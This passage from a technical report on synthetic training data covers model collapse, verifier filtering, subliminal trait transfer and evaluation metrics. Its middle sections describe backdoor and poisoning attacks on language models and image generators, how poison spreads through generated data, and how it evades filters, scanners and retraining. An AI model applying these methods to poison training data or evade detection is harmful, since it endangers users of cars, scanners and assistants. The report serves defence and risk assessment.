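With a 1% share, the second term is only 0.0001, which is negligible for 10,000 examples and doubles an already tiny error at a million. The 1% figure is correct in that more data can't remove the last part of the error, but it doesn't mean that a 1% share ruins a model. Giving the synthetic examples less weight doesn't solve the problem, because in this setting the best weight approaches zero as the dataset grows.

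Dohmatob and colleagues saw a similar levelling off in small networks trained on handwritten digits. When they trained GPT-2 models on simple stories, adding synthetic stories made the models improve more slowly as the amount of data grew. They expect the improvement to stop eventually, but the experiment did not reach that point. Poor synthetic data often harmed larger models more, although the theory predicts that this can reverse when a model is very large relative to its dataset.

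### What separates the two sides

Much of the disagreement is about what the generator gets wrong. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' calculation, each generator's errors are random noise around the right answer, and they shrink when each generation has more examples. Dohmatob and colleagues assume the generator follows a wrong rule, so adding more of its output won't correct the mistake. Examples include a simulator that gives every wet road the grip of a dry one and a generator that has learned a hospital's tendency to miss a disease in women. Keeping the old data helps with both kinds of error, but if the rule is wrong, the developer has to correct the generator or stop adding its output.

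The two sides also use the word "collapse" differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, examined 28 papers and found eight definitions, including any increase in error, error that grows without limit, and the disappearance of rare data. In one disputed experiment, the distance between generated and real faces doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited their graph of it as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse.

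Even the proof for normal distributions is easy to misread. Schaeffer and colleagues show that the average distance from the original distribution grows without limit because the mean keeps drifting away. The loss of variance is real but adds only a bounded amount to that distance. They also note that perplexity in the Wikipedia experiment levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above that of the first model, which is not collapse under several of the definitions.

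Schaeffer, who also worked on the accumulation experiments, and his colleagues argue that the catastrophic forecasts depend on unrealistic assumptions, because developers of large language models keep their old data, collect more and filter them better. Using Shumailov and colleagues' model of categories, they estimate that trillions of generations could pass before a web-sized dataset showed the onset of total collapse. But they also expect models to lose rare data, and say that nobody knows how much or how quickly. For a safety case, that loss matters more than the reassurance about the average. Their assumptions also describe companies that train on much of the web. A manufacturer may have only a few dozen real images of a target, and would be close to the replacement policy if it passed only generated images on to the next project.

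Research since 2025 has mainly clarified when accumulation prevents collapse. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions, it does so in maximum-likelihood models even as the real share vanishes, provided that the number of samples grows slowly with the number of generations. The paper also constructs cases in which models collapse arbitrarily fast despite accumulation, although the same type of model would learn the true distribution given enough real data. These cases are artificial, but they show that keeping the data does not always prevent collapse.

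*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats the changes in a model's parameters as a random walk and finds that biased estimation speeds up collapse. In an example using the normal distribution, the median chain kept 13% of its variance with the biased estimate and about 36% with the corrected one. According to *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025), diffusion models trained repeatedly on generated images gradually shift from generating new images to reproducing their training images. Counting the images in a dataset would then overestimate its variety.

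### Checking the generated data

*Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) proposes filtering generated data with a verifier, which may be a program, a person or another model. Recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one, so a verifier can be useful even if it makes mistakes.

They calculate how good it has to be for a task with two possible labels. The generator gives the wrong label with probability $p$. The verifier keeps a correctly labelled example with probability $\phi$ and a wrongly labelled one with probability $\psi$. Correct examples outnumber wrong ones after filtering if $(1-p)\phi > p\psi$, which is the same as

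$$p < p_\star = \frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}$$

Without filtering, $\psi = \phi$ and the limit is 50% wrong labels. A verifier that keeps 90% of the correct examples and 30% of the wrong ones raises the limit to 75%. In theory, with unlimited data, a simple classifier trained on the filtered examples gets every answer right if the share of wrong labels before filtering is below the limit, and every answer wrong if it is above. With finite data, accuracy falls more gradually as that share increases.

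Feng and colleagues tested training on model output with a mathematical task in which a program can check the answers. They first trained a network on 200,000 examples to compute the eigenvalues (numbers that characterise a matrix) of small matrices. Its single best answer was within 1% of the truth in 20.2% of cases. When it produced 50 candidates, at least one was that accurate in 60.4% of cases, but the candidate it rated most likely was that accurate in only 19.2%. The network's own ratings were therefore a poor way to select good answers. A new network trained on 10 million unfiltered answers from the first did worse than the original, while filtering the answers with a perfect checker nearly doubled the accuracy.

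They found it harder to choose a verifier for news summaries. Llama-2, a language model fine-tuned on an eighth of a dataset of human-written summaries, wrote new summaries for all the articles. The researchers then compared ways of selecting which of these to train on:

- Selecting the summaries that shared most words with the human-written ones worked best. A model trained on the top eighth even beat one trained on all the human summaries.
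- Selecting the summaries that Llama-2 itself found most predictable also produced a model better than the original generator.
- Selecting with Llama-3, which writes better summaries, was about as good as choosing at random.

A stronger model is not necessarily a better verifier, so a developer has to measure $\phi$ and $\psi$ on examples with known answers. The best method in this experiment used a human summary of every article, but a developer who generates data to make up for missing labels will not have such summaries.

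A verifier also can't restore anything that the generator has stopped producing, and it may make rare cases rarer. Suppose it keeps 90% of correct ordinary scenes but only 30% of correct scenes with a wheelchair user, because they are unusual. One round of filtering then cuts the share of wheelchair scenes to about a third of what it was. The overall $\phi$ would still be almost 90%, so a developer who wants to protect rare cases has to measure $\phi$ separately for each kind. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama-2's self-selection worked partly because it favoured examples that were easy to learn. That may be fine for news summaries, but it is a bad way to choose scenes for a car.

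### Traits that pass unnoticed from teacher to student

A model can also inherit a trait from another model through data that would pass every check on individual samples. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers instruct a "teacher" language model to have a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and then ask it to continue sequences of numbers like "845, 778, 982". They fine-tune a "student" model on the teacher's numbers alone. The student sometimes becomes obsessed with cats too. It names the cat as its favourite animal and may also start making cat puns.

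Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model. Schrodi and colleagues (2025) later showed it in Google's Gemma-3-4B.

The effect depends on the teacher and student starting from the same base model, and a short calculation suggests why. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights of the base model, and suppose that the teacher's trait amounts to a small change $\Delta$ in them. On some input, the teacher's output differs from the base model's by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ describes how the output responds to each weight. If the student starts at $\theta_0$ and training moves its output towards the teacher's, the first small step changes its weights by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The part of this step that points in the teacher's direction is proportional to

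$$\Delta^{\top}\big(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\big) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

This is never negative, whatever the input is about. Learning to imitate the teacher's numbers therefore moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, and the student may acquire the trait as a result. If the student has a different base model, the same change $\Delta$ would have a different effect when applied to its weights, so there is no reason to expect the student to acquire the trait.

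The calculation gives the direction of the change but not its size, which may be too small to matter. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. If this is right, developers might avoid the problem by training all the weights, but many use LoRA because full fine-tuning of a large model is expensive. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't easily tell whether LoRA also explains the effect in the GPT models.

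Reading the data would not reveal the trait, because the numbers contain no reference to cats. A filter for suspicious words would find nothing to remove, and a verifier would pass each sequence as a valid continuation. The trait could lie in slight differences, spread over the whole dataset, in how often the teacher chooses certain numbers. A person would see no meaning in these differences, and a model with different weights might not pick up the trait from them. An attacker might try to pass on a trait this way deliberately, but the teacher's developer could also do so without knowing that the teacher has it.

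Perception models in cars or scanners may or may not be affected in the same way, but their developers also train small student models on the output of larger teachers. They can reduce the risk by generating data with a model built on a different base from the student's, but only if the provenance record names the generator and its base model. They can also test the student for unwanted behaviour, including behaviour unrelated to the subject of the training data. Such tests find only the traits that somebody thinks to look for, so developers should also examine the teacher before using its output.

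## Can an attacker's data reach a model through synthetic data?

An attacker's data can reach a model through synthetic data, most easily if the attacker has tampered with the generator. In experiments, image classifiers learned backdoors from a compromised generator and stayed accurate on ordinary images. Poison spreads less readily through text because a poisoned language model rarely reproduces it when answering ordinary questions. However, researchers have found a modified attack that does spread. The filters and scans researchers tried against these attacks missed much of the poison.

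### Why an accuracy test misses a backdoor

An attacker who poisons data may control anything from a few web pages to a whole dataset offered for download, and doesn't need access to the training software or the finished product.

A developer will probably notice poisoning that makes a model worse at everything, but a backdoor barely affects the test score. Suppose that a road-sign classifier is right on 99% of ordinary images but reads every stop sign that carries the trigger as a speed limit. A test set without the trigger would not reveal the backdoor. If one of 10,000 test images did contain it, the score would fall by 0.01 percentage points, which is one more mistake among about a hundred others. On the road, the car could drive through a junction whenever somebody had put the trigger on the stop sign. A backdoor could also make a pedestrian detector miss a person, or make a diagnostic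 model report no disease in a scan that shows it.

Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that get the answer the attacker wants. In *TEMPO-Diffusion*, Aiken, Branco and colleagues (2026) recount that an early demonstration, BadNets, caused classifiers to misread marked stop signs more than 90% of the time, and that later work extended such attacks from image files to physical objects.

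Checking labels won't reveal a clean-label attack, because every poisoned image has its correct label. The model learns the trigger as another sign of the class.

### How many poisoned examples it takes

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch to test researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker needs to control some percentage of the training data, which would make models trained on more data harder to poison. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per weight, and the two smaller sizes also on half and on double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data and ran every combination three times.

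The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. In the tests, it worked at every model size with 250 documents but never with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens and 0.0035% of the smallest model's.

In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their percentage of the data. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. For a given number of poisoned examples, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the attack's success rate.

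A likely reason is that the clean data never contain the trigger, so nothing in them contradicts the backdoor. This would also explain an apparent conflict with Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), who in *Phantom Transfer* gave models a hidden liking for a subject, such as Catholicism, without any trigger. In their experiments, the percentage of poisoned examples mattered. A dataset of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples was as potent as one with twice as many of each. A general preference affects answers to ordinary questions, so clean examples weaken it.

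The figure of 250 may not hold for other systems. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a backdoor that makes a model take harmful actions in one particular situation may need more examples. The largest model tested was trained on 260 billion tokens, whereas commercial models such as Arcee's Trinity Large are trained on many trillions. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their pre-training backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The experiments covered only text, so they provide no figure for systems that use camera or scanner data.

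Even so, getting 250 documents into a web-scale dataset looks feasible. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text of Wikipedia, which would be about 0.27% of one widely used training set. That is about 1,700 times the share that was enough to poison their largest model. Fine-tuning data often come from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, but researchers have studied that route much less.

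### Text from a poisoned language model

If one company unknowingly trains a model on poisoned text, and a second company uses that model to write training data, the poison could reach the second company's model. In *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary poison mostly doesn't spread this way. They poisoned 2% of the fine-tuning data of an 8-billion-weight Llama-3 model, then had it answer ordinary questions from the same public datasets. Most of the attacks worked well on the poisoned model, but the attacker's content appeared in at most 1.1% of the synthetic answers, and usually in less than 0.5%.

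The reason is that few people ask about the poisoned subject. If a share $q$ of the questions would set off the poison, and the model then gives the attacker's answer with probability $s$, the poisoned share of the synthetic data is about

$$q \times s$$

Liang and colleagues examined 4.3 million questions and found that $q$ was between 0.00% and 0.24%, depending on the dataset and the subject. Poisoning the first model more heavily can raise $s$ to at most 1, but it can't raise $q$, because the second company chooses the questions.

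This argument is less reassuring for very large synthetic datasets. In one set of 939,343 questions, about 850 (0.09%) touched on the poisoned subject. If Souly and colleagues are right that the count matters more than the percentage, 850 slanted answers could be enough to affect the next model. The argument is much more reassuring for a backdoor with a secret trigger phrase, since ordinary users will almost never type the phrase and $q$ is practically zero.

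Liang and colleagues then changed the attack so that it no longer depended on $q$. They hid the attacker's text inside answers to unrelated questions, and the poisoned model learned to insert it almost anywhere. For five known backdoor attacks, this raised the poisoned share of the synthetic answers from below 0.5% to between 22% and 79%. The attacker's content was far more common in these answers than in the data that had poisoned the first model. They report that models trained on the synthetic answers were about as badly affected as the first model, and that the effect persisted over five generations.

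The modified attack can be less effective. In a test where the trigger makes a model refuse to answer, four of the five attacks had succeeded at least 96% of the time on the first model, but their modified forms succeeded only 27% to 58% of the time. Mixing the old and new forms recovered most of the difference. The inserted text can also be conspicuous. In one published example, a calculation of a restaurant's meat bill begins by stating that the mathematical constant $e$ is 3.14. In another, the model inserts the same claim and then points out that 3.14 is the value of π. When the researchers had a language model blend the attacker's text into its surroundings, the poisoned share in one scenario fell from 58% to 23%. A person who read a few dozen samples might well notice the unblended text, but developers rarely read much of what they generate.

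### Images from a poisoned generator

Makers of cars and scanners are more likely to face this problem with images. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Chain Backdoor*, consider an attacker who publishes a diffusion model for others to download. The model generates realistic images that match their labels, but the images of one class contain a hidden pattern. A developer mixes the generated images with an equal number of real ones and trains a classifier on them. The classifier learns to assign that class to anything that contains the pattern, even though the attacker never accesses the developer's own data.

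Lu and colleagues compared this route with poisoning the real images directly. The ranges cover five kinds of trigger for CIFAR-10 and two for ImageNet, and the last column gives the classifier's accuracy when the generator was not poisoned:

| Generator | Attack success, real images poisoned | Attack success through the generator | Clean accuracy, poisoned generator | Clean accuracy, unpoisoned generator |
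|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, whole class poisoned | 67.3–98.8% | 63.3–99.6% | 94.2–94.4% | 94.5% |
| CIFAR-10, half the class poisoned | 36.2–97.9% | 14.1–76.3% | 94.2–94.6% | 94.5% |
| Ten ImageNet classes, trained from scratch | 74.5–75.6% | 51.6–66.8% | 84.4–85.6% | 86.2% |
| Ten ImageNet classes, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion | – | 46.5–63.7% | 84.8–85.2% | 86.5% |

On the ImageNet classes, a classifier trained only on the real images scored 82.4%. A developer who compared accuracy before and after adding the poisoned generator's images would have seen a gain of at least two points and concluded that the generator was useful. The developer could see the loss in accuracy only by comparing the poisoned generator with an unpoisoned copy, which they would not normally have.

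The second row probably best represents an attacker who can only slip images into the training data of somebody else's generator, because such an attacker would rarely control a whole class. When the attacker controls only part of a class, the generator reproduces the pattern less consistently, and the attack weakens much more than direct poisoning does. An attacker who publishes the generator avoids this problem. Training a generator from scratch takes hundreds of hours on graphics processors, but Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, a popular open model, in about an hour. The attack still needs some expertise, because simple fine-tuning produced a success rate of only 2.5% with one of the triggers.

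Aiken and colleagues apply the idea to road signs. They criticise earlier attacks on diffusion models for assuming that the attacker can control the random noise from which the victim's copy starts each image. Their generator needs no further input from the attacker once the victim has downloaded it. It produces subtly altered images of a chosen class of sign at a preset rate, and attacks on classifiers trained on its output had high success rates. This is a realistic danger for a small team that lacks images of some signs and downloads a specialised generator from a public website, but much less so for a company that trains its own generator on its own recordings.

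Lapid and Dubin (2025), in *Losing Control*, demonstrate only the first step of such an attack. They poisoned a ControlNet, an add-on that lets users guide a diffusion model with an outline or a depth map, but did not train another model on the images it produced. Depending on the model and dataset, the poisoned ControlNet produced the attacker's chosen image for 64% to 100% of outlines containing the trigger. A developer who made outlines from untampered photographs would normally get clean images, because the trigger has to be in the outline. Lapid and Dubin, who work for a security company, point out that Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, hosts more than 1,100 ControlNets and does little to verify them.

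For driving, the most worrying case is a poisoned world model, because one model could generate training journeys for many driving systems. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026) says such a model could look accurate on average and still fail in the situations that matter most for safety. This is an inference from attacks on other kinds of generator, and nobody seems to have measured it on a driving system. *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026) notes that the evidence for backdoors spreading through image generators comes mainly from diffusion models. It may not apply to flow-based generators, a related type that learns a continuous path from noise to image.

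An attacker could also tamper with the generator's output rather than the generator itself. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) found that existing image triggers work less well on generated images than on real ones. An unpoisoned classifier was more confident in the attacker's target class on the generated images, so a classifier trained on them may rely less on the trigger. But attackers can adapt their triggers to generated images, as Lu and colleagues adapted theirs to survive fine-tuning.

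### Provenance, signatures and approved generators

A digital signature lets a developer check that a dataset or a set of weights is exactly what the signer released. It doesn't show whether the file was clean when it was signed, so a poisoned generator passes the check if the attacker signed it. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports that Hugging Face has introduced model signing and automatic vulnerability scans, but that adoption is limited and no standard integrity check works across platforms. It also describes a file format that stops a model file from running malicious code when someone opens it, but this doesn't address backdoors, which are in the weights.

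Provenance records are most useful after someone discovers a problem. If researchers find a backdoor in a generator a year after its release, a developer who recorded which version produced which images can remove the affected images and retrain every model that used them. Without those records, the developer can't tell which products are affected. The records have to include the generator's name, its base model and any later fine-tuning, because an attacker can fine-tune a well-known model and publish the result under a similar name.

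Restricting the choice of generator does more to prevent an attack, because both the road-sign attack and the one Lu and colleagues tested depend on a victim who downloads a stranger's model. A company could allow only weights obtained from the original developer and checked against a signature, or it could train a generator on its own recordings. Such a rule takes away the access the attacker needs, though I know of no measurement of how many attacks it would stop.

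The rule has gaps. Large general-purpose generators learn from web data that anybody can alter, so a reputable developer could release a poisoned model without knowing it. A company's own recordings may also lack the rare cases it wanted synthetic data to cover.

### Filtering the training data

Filters are meant to remove poisoned examples before training, usually by detecting outliers. Liang and colleagues tested one that flags text with sudden changes in perplexity, since a passage that doesn't belong is harder to predict. It caught 87.2% of samples with crudely inserted text, but only 29.2% when the attacker chose the position carefully and blended the text in. In both cases it also flagged 13.6% of the clean samples.

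If 200 of 10,000 samples are poisoned, the filter at the lower detection rate removes 58 of them, along with 1,333 clean samples. This leaves 142 poisoned samples and reduces their share of the data only from 2% to about 1.6%.

Draganov and colleagues gave their filters far more information about the attack. Their poisoned datasets consisted of short answers by a model with a hidden preference, such as a liking for the United Kingdom, from which software had removed every visible reference to the subject. One filter was a language model that was told exactly how the attack worked and what its target was. Another defence used a different model to rewrite every answer. None of the 11 defences, one of which was a control that removed a random tenth of the samples, reliably stopped the attack. A classifier trained on labelled examples of the poison was only about 30% accurate on a task with five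 options, where guessing would give 20%.

The preference also passed between unrelated models. For one subject, the attack using data from Google's Gemma-3 succeeded 74% of the time on a Llama model and 96% on a Qwen model, compared with 0% after training on clean data. Choosing a generator with a different base model helps against unintended trait transfer, but it is therefore not a dependable defence against a deliberate attack. However, the main experiments used entirely poisoned datasets and measured success by how often a model named the subject as its favourite. The attack is most plausible where a developer takes a whole synthetic dataset from an outside supplier.

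Filters are still worth running, because the same word-frequency check and language-model judge did stop more conventional attacks. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) passed social biases to models through harmless-looking text, and in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* they suggest a statistical score that may help to screen for such biases.

Poisoned images are especially hard for outlier filters to catch when they come from a generator. If the generator puts the attacker's pattern in every image of a class, a poisoned image looks typical of the generated images in that class. The developer could compare them with real images of the same class, but real and synthetic images differ even without an attack. Odunlami and colleagues' network could almost always tell the two apart, so a developer might easily mistake the attacker's pattern for the usual domain gap.

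Influence methods work backwards from a model's answer to estimate how much each training example contributed to it. If an investigator has a triggered image that the model gets wrong, these methods may identify the poisoned examples. Before anyone has found the trigger, investigators have no wrong answer to start from. Draganov and colleagues did not include influence methods among their defences, so it remains unclear whether these methods could trace a preference spread thinly over thousands of examples.

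### Inspecting and retraining the model

Neural Cleanse, a well-known scanner for image classifiers, tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each class, it searches for the smallest change that makes the classifier assign any image to that class. If one class needs a much smaller change than the others, the scanner reports a possible backdoor. Lu and colleagues ran it on classifiers that had learned backdoors from their fine-tuned generator, and it flagged none of them. For one trigger, it rated the classifier less suspicious than one poisoned directly with the original form of that trigger.

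They also tried Fine-Pruning, which removes the parts of a network that are least active on clean images, on the theory that the backdoor is there. No amount of pruning removed the backdoor while preserving accuracy. They tried only two methods, both from before 2020, and newer ones might do better.

A developer can inspect the generator instead. Aiken and colleagues describe three approaches: checking the starting noise for anomalies, reconstructing a trigger from the model, and looking for suspicious similarities among the generator's outputs. Checking the noise can't catch a generator like theirs, which works from ordinary noise. Looking for similarities is also likely to work poorly, because their generator varies both the altered images and the position of the alteration.

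Draganov and colleagues had automated auditors question the finished language model about its preferences. The audits sometimes detected the attack when every filter had failed, but they did worse when the preference appeared only after a password. The researchers recommend using audits alongside provenance records and checks on the dataset as a whole.

Retraining on trusted data might remove a backdoor that nobody has found. Souly and colleagues tested this with a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. After at least 1,700 further training steps on clean text, the trigger worked less often, but the decline was slow and depended on how the poison had been mixed into the training data. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. A developer therefore can't rely on a fixed amount of retraining to remove a backdoor.

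Training on trusted and synthetic data together is not enough to keep a backdoor out either. Half the images in Lu and colleagues' main experiments were real and clean, and the classifiers still learned the backdoor. Paxton and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on a small share of real images closes much of the domain gap, but they did not study attacks. A large gain in accuracy after such fine-tuning is not evidence that it removed a backdoor.

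### What a clean scan is worth

A large test without failures is informative about ordinary faults. If a classifier makes no mistakes on 30,000 randomly chosen images, its error rate on images of that kind is below about 1 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. The calculation doesn't apply to a backdoor, because the attacker chooses a trigger that the test images are unlikely to contain. Testing every possible trigger is infeasible, since a patch of 10 by 10 grey pixels with 256 levels of brightness can take about $10^{241}$ forms. Every scanner therefore has to rely on assumptions about what triggers look like.

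The value of a clean scan depends on how often the scanner would have caught a backdoor. Suppose that 1 in 100 generators on a website has one, and that a scanner detects 60% of them and never raises a false alarm. The probability that a generator which passes has a backdoor is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.4}{0.01 \times 0.4 + 0.99} \approx 0.4\%$$

The scan cuts the risk by more than half if it detects 60% of backdoors, but that figure would come from tests on known attacks. An attacker can download the same scanner and adjust the backdoor until the scanner misses it. The detection rate against that attacker may be close to zero, which would leave the risk at about 1%.

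A positive result is much more convincing than a negative one, since anyone can put the suspected trigger into an image and see what the model does. To learn how far to trust a negative result, a developer can have a separate team plant backdoors in copies of the model and count how many the scanner finds. If it finds 18 out of 20, the safety case can state that rate and describe the kinds of backdoor the team planted. That rate would still overestimate the scanner's chance of finding a backdoor designed to avoid it.

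## How do you test whether a synthetic dataset is good enough?

The most direct test is to train a model on the synthetic data and measure how well it performs on real data that were not used to make the synthetic data. Comparing the statistics of the two datasets takes less work and can expose faults in the generator, but passing such a comparison is neither necessary nor sufficient for a dataset to produce a good model. All the worthwhile tests need some real data, which is a problem because developers usually turn to synthetic data when they don't have enough real data.

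### Columns, pairs of columns and image statistics

The simplest check compares the real and synthetic data one variable at a time, such as patient age in a hospital table. A synthetic table can pass this check even if the relationships between its columns are wrong. For example, it could have the right share of men and the right share of pregnancies but list some of the men as pregnant.

Data holders therefore often compare pairs of columns too. Kulynych and colleagues describe the usual procedure, in which the data holder chooses a set of analyses, runs each analysis $f$ on the real table $S$ and the synthetic table $\tilde S$, and records the discrepancy $|f(S)-f(\tilde S)|$. If the analyses are the frequencies of each combination of values in each pair of columns, small discrepancies show that the synthetic table preserves correlations.

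A synthetic dataset can match the real data on every pair of columns and still miss a pattern that involves three. Suppose that half the patients take drug A and half take drug B, and that half of each group carry a gene variant. A side effect occurs only in carriers who take A and non-carriers who take B. The rate of the side effect is then 50% for either drug, and 50% with or without the variant. A generator that filled in all three columns by independent coin tosses would match every column and every pair, but a doctor couldn't use its table to work out who is at risk. Testing triples would catch this, but a table with 50 columns has 1,225 pairs, 19,600 triples and 230,300 sets of four.

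A data holder who knows exactly which analyses users will run can test the synthetic table on those analyses. But then, as Kulynych and colleagues point out, the data holder could just share the results instead of a synthetic table. Sometimes the error measured on one analysis also limits the error on another. For example, the difference in low-order frequencies limits how much worse a logistic regression trained on the synthetic table can be than one trained on the real table. Deriving such limits for more complex models is hard.

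Images have no columns of this kind, so developers compute summary statistics for each image. Thales chose statistics that would reveal typical GAN defects in its acoustic images. One was the spectral centroid, the average of the spatial frequencies in an image, weighted by their strength. It rises with fine detail and noise and falls with broad, smooth patterns. The synthetic images had a much lower centroid than the real ones, for both targets and clutter. Another statistic, based on the grey-level co-occurrence matrix, measures how similar pixels are to others at a fixed distance and angle. It was higher for the synthetic images, which could mean that the GAN was repeating patches of texture, or only that the scenes contained less noise and clutter.

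Such statistics are useful for finding what to fix in the data, but they are a poor basis for deciding whether to use it. Thales states that statistically different images can work equally well for training. It is also easy to pass the check without solving the problem. For example, adding random noise to every synthetic image would raise the spectral centroid without making the target more realistic.

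### Fréchet inception distance

The most common single score for generated images is the Fréchet inception distance, or FID. An image classifier called Inception, trained on ImageNet photographs, converts each image into 2,048 numbers, known as features. The developer computes the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the features for the real images ($r$) and the synthetic ones ($s$), then combines them:

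$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert\mu_r-\mu_s\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_s-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_s)^{1/2}\big)$$

A lower score is better, and a score of zero indicates that the means and covariances match. With only one feature, the formula reduces to $(\mu_r-\mu_s)^2+(\sigma_r-\sigma_s)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. This version makes it easy to see what FID can hide.

Rare cases hardly affect the score. Suppose the feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in ordinary images, but one real image in 1,000 is unusual and has the value 5. A generator that omits all the unusual images but is otherwise perfect gets a score of about 0.00017. A generator that includes them but makes every image slightly too bright, which shifts the feature by 0.1, gets about 0.01, which is 60 times worse. For a safety-critical product, the generator that omits the unusual images should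 probably get the worse score.

FID also compares only the mean and covariance of the real and generated distributions. If half the real images have the value $-1$ and half have $+1$, a generator that produces a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 gets a perfect score of zero, although much of its output lies in the gap between the two real groups.

The score also depends on the number of images. Small samples give poor estimates of the covariance, which raises the score even when both sets come from the same source. Two scores are therefore comparable only if the developer used the same number of images for both. Twenty-eight real targets are far too few to estimate the covariance of 2,048 features, so an FID for the acoustic targets would mean very little.

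Inception learned its features from everyday photographs, and there is no strong reason to expect the same features to matter in a sonar image or a CT scan. The choice of network can matter a lot even for ordinary photographs. Paxton and colleagues compared a better and a poorer synthetic version of CIFAR-10, using features from three networks to measure the distance between the centres of the real and synthetic images in each of the ten classes. With DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn from images alone, the better dataset was closer to the real one in all ten classes. With CLIP, which learns to match images with text, it was farther away in eight of the ten, so a developer who relied on CLIP could have chosen the poorer dataset. The size of the disagreement is uncertain because the researchers first compressed the features to two dimensions, which can distort distances.

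### Precision, recall, density and coverage

One generator may produce convincing images of only a few kinds of scene, while another covers a wide range of scenes but produces many bad images. Both may get the same Fréchet inception distance (FID), so it is more useful to measure realism and variety separately, usually with nearest-neighbour methods.

The ball $B(x_i)$ is centred on a real example $x_i$ and just reaches its $k$-th nearest real neighbour, with distance again measured between features. Precision is the share of synthetic examples that fall inside at least one of these balls. Recall is the share of real examples that fall inside at least one ball centred on a synthetic example, where each ball just reaches that example's $k$-th nearest synthetic neighbour. These measures describe a dataset, unlike a detector's precision and recall, which describe its predictions.

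Unusual examples can distort both measures. Suppose most real images of pedestrians are close together and one, of a person lying in the road, is far from the rest. The ball around that image is very large because its nearest neighbours are distant. Synthetic images that resemble nothing on any road may fall inside it and be counted as realistic, which inflates precision. An odd synthetic image can inflate recall in the same way.

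Density and coverage reduce the problem. With $N$ real examples $x_i$ and $M$ synthetic examples $y_j$,

$$\text{density} = \frac{1}{kM}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\#\{i : y_j\in B(x_i)\}, \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{i : \text{some } y_j\in B(x_i)\}$$

where $\#$ means "the number of". Density rewards a synthetic example for every real ball that contains it, so a stray image inside one oversized ball adds little. It can exceed 1. Coverage uses only the balls around real examples, so odd synthetic images can't inflate it. Even a perfect generator doesn't reach 100%, since by chance some balls will contain no synthetic example. With $k=5$ and equally large datasets, the expected value is about 97%.

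High density and coverage show that most synthetic examples are near real ones in the chosen feature space and that most real examples have a synthetic one nearby, but not that the labels are right. Coverage also can't reveal what is missing from the real sample, such as a kind of accident that no camera has recorded. Because it is an average, a generator that never produces a wheelchair user may score almost as high as one that does. The developer should therefore compute coverage separately for each safety-relevant group that has enough real examples.

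### A classifier that tells real from synthetic

A developer can compare real and synthetic data without choosing a statistic by training a classifier to separate them and testing it on examples it has not seen. If the test set contains equal numbers of each, an accuracy near 50% means that the classifier could find no difference.

Accuracy has an exact meaning for the best possible classifier. Let $TV$ be the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the real and synthetic distributions give to any set of examples. Then

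$$\text{best accuracy} = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,TV$$

If the best possible classifier scored 52%, $TV$ would be 0.04, and no model's error rate could differ by more than four percentage points between synthetic and real data, provided that the comparison included the labels. But nobody knows how well the best possible classifier would do, and a trained one gives only a lower limit on $TV$. A weak classifier therefore makes a synthetic dataset look better than it is, just as a weak attack makes a defence look stronger than it is.

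Even an ideal classifier would be an insensitive test for missing rare cases. If a generator omitted a kind of scene that makes up 0.05% of real driving and reproduced everything else correctly, the best accuracy in telling real from synthetic scenes would be 50.025%, compared with 50% for guessing.

High accuracy is also hard to interpret, because the classifier may be relying on an irrelevant difference, such as a watermark, a file format or a faint regular pattern in the noise. Odunlami and colleagues could separate real from synthetic animals almost perfectly, yet ordinary networks trained on the synthetic images usually did far better on real ones than the worst case. When accuracy is high, a developer should find out which features the classifier used and check whether the product's model also relies on them.

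### Near-copies of the source records

Developers also need to test whether the generator has copied its training data. A generator that did so would do very well on all the comparisons above, but its output would add nothing to the real data and would expose the people in it.

The standard test checks whether the generator has copied its training data. The developer randomly splits the real records into two halves and trains the generator on one. Software then searches both halves for the real record nearest to each synthetic record. If the generator has learned general patterns, the nearest record should be in the training half about 50% of the time. With 5,000 synthetic records, between about 2,430 and 2,570 would be closest to the training half by chance, so a count of 2,900 would be clear evidence of copying.

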